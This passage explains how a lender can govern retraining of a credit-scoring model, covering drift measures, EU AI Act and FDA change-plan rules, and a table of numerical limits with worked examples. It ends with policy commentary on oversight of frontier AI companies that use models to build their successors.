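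States may act sooner. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners.

### Why automatic retraining is risky

A credit model can become outdated in two ways. In data drift, the applicants change, for instance because the lender starts advertising to students. In concept drift, the same kind of applicant behaves differently, for example when a recession makes a once-safe income unreliable. Lenders can detect data drift at once, but they may have to wait a year or more for the defaults that reveal concept drift.

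Credit analysts often measure data drift with the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_{i} (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here $e_i$ is the share of people in risk band $i$ when the lender built the model, and $a_i$ is the share now. Suppose the low, medium and high bands held 50%, 30% and 20% of applicants and now hold 35%, 30% and 35%. The index is then about 0.14. By convention, analysts investigate an index above 0.10 and treat anything above 0.25 as a major shift. These cut-offs are the same for every sample size, but with ten bands and only 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an index of about 0.09 on average.

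Someone should check the data before an alarm triggers retraining, because a fault in the data may have caused the alarm. If a software update starts recording incomes in the wrong currency, the index will jump, and a system that retrains automatically will learn from the faulty records.

The lender also stops seeing some of its mistakes once the model is in use. Suppose the model would have approved 700 of the 1,000 hidden test loans, of which 70 defaulted, and refused 300, of which 130 were repaid. That makes 200 errors. After release, the lender will see defaults among the people it approves, but it won't learn which refused applicants would have repaid. If it retrains only on approved loans, the next model will have even less data on the people the first one turned away.

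The lender could learn more by approving a few applicants at random from those the model would refuse. But 170 of the 300 test borrowers whom the model would refuse defaulted, so 50 such loans would lead to about 28 defaults, which would harm the borrowers as well as the lender. Small loans to applicants just below the cut-off would lose less money and do less harm, but they would reveal little about applicants further below it.

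### Changes fixed in advance

Under Article 43(4) of the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the provider's formal check that the system meets the rules. If every retraining required one, lenders might put off updates they need. The Act therefore exempts changes that the provider predetermined at the first assessment and described in the technical documentation.

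The exemption covers systems that "continue to learn" after release, but whether that includes a model the lender freezes and retrains once a year is unclear. The Act's definition of a substantial modification covers only changes that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. A planned yearly retraining should therefore be exempt under either provision, but no court has settled the question.

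How much the lender changes also matters, because larger changes are harder to describe in advance. Refitting the same pipeline to newer loans is easy to describe. For a new search over many algorithms, the lender can describe the search space but not which algorithm will be selected. If an agent may rewrite the whole program, the lender can describe almost nothing in advance, so "the agent will improve the model" would be a poor candidate for the exemption.

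US medical-device law has a more developed version of this idea. Since 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with a device. Once the plan is authorised, they can make the listed changes without a new application. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance for AI devices, the plan should include a description of each planned change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. The protocol covers data, retraining, performance tests and how the update will reach users.

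The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale, whereas a lender under the AI Act assesses its own. A lender could approve vague limits that never stop an update, so it should have someone outside the team try to find a harmful change that the plan would permit. SR 26-2 has no equivalent exemption, but a written plan would still give a US examiner something definite to check.

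### A plan with numerical limits

The table shows an example plan for the lender's model. The numbers are illustrative, and the risk committee would have to justify the numbers it chose.

| Stage | Limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted change | Newer loans and new hyperparameters within listed ranges; same target, features and algorithm | Anything else counts as a new model |
| Monthly drift check | PSI above 0.10 | Staff check the data |
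| Monthly drift check | PSI above 0.25 | Underwriters also review every approval |
| Default check | 120 or more defaults in 1,000 approved loans | Staff check the data, then retrain |
| Old model against new | New model better by at least two standard errors | Otherwise the old model stays |
| Fairness | Approval gap of at most 5 points | Otherwise the lender rejects the new model |
| Changed decisions | At most 10% compared with the current model and 20% compared with the first | Otherwise a new assessment |
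| Approval | Reviewer can veto; executive signs | No automatic release |
| First 1,000 applicants | Approval rate within 5 points of the trial month | Otherwise rollback |

In the test, 10% of the borrowers the model approved defaulted, so the lender expects about 100 defaults in 1,000 loans. The default check raises an alarm at 120. If the true rate is still 10%, chance will cause a false alarm in only about one check in 50. If the rate has risen to 13%, the check will detect the rise about five times in six. The 10% is an estimate from 700 loans, so an early alarm might mean that the true rate was above 10% from the start.

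Suppose the lender counts 120 defaults, finds no fault in the data and retrains. It needs the newest loans for both training and testing, so it uses cross-validation. The new model would have refused 80 of the 1,000 borrowers, of whom 50 defaulted and 30 repaid. The old model was therefore wrong about 50 loans that the new one gets right, and the new one is wrong about 30 that the old one got right. The rule in the table is

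$$b - c \ge 2\sqrt{b + c}$$

where $b$ is the number of loans that only the old model gets wrong and $c$ is the number that only the new model gets wrong. Here the difference is 20 and the threshold is about 17.9, so the new model passes. With 45 and 35 it would fail, because a difference of 10 could easily be luck.

This comparison covers only people the old model approved. As at the first release, an underwriter should review applications that the new model approves but the old one would have refused.

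The limits on changed decisions compare each version of the model with both the previous version and the first, so that small updates can't add up to a large change. If each retraining could reverse 10% of decisions and were compared only with the previous version, five retrainings could change as many as half of all decisions without breaking the limit. The lender can run both comparisons on recent applications without waiting to see who repays.

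The new model scores applicants for a month while the old one still makes the decisions, which gives the lender an expected approval rate. If the rate among the first 1,000 applicants the new model decides on differs from this by more than 5 percentage points, something has probably gone wrong, since chance would rarely cause so large a gap.

To roll back, the lender needs the old model's file, its software and a way to switch back that staff have tested. The old model may have become unreliable, which could be why the lender retrained, so the plan should name a second fallback, such as review by underwriters. Rollback doesn't undo decisions the faulty version has already made. The lender should reconsider every applicant that version refused, but it can't withdraw loans it has already made.

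### When AI helps build its successor

Frontier AI companies face a larger version of this problem, because their models increasingly help to build the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. Companies would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). A waiting period does little unless someone decides beforehand which findings would extend it, much as the lender's plan specifies what stops an update.

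The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors first. Auditors could still give outsiders a better view of how these companies use AI to develop AI. But a company that hires its own auditor can replace it, and a voluntary agreement gives the auditor no power to stop a release.
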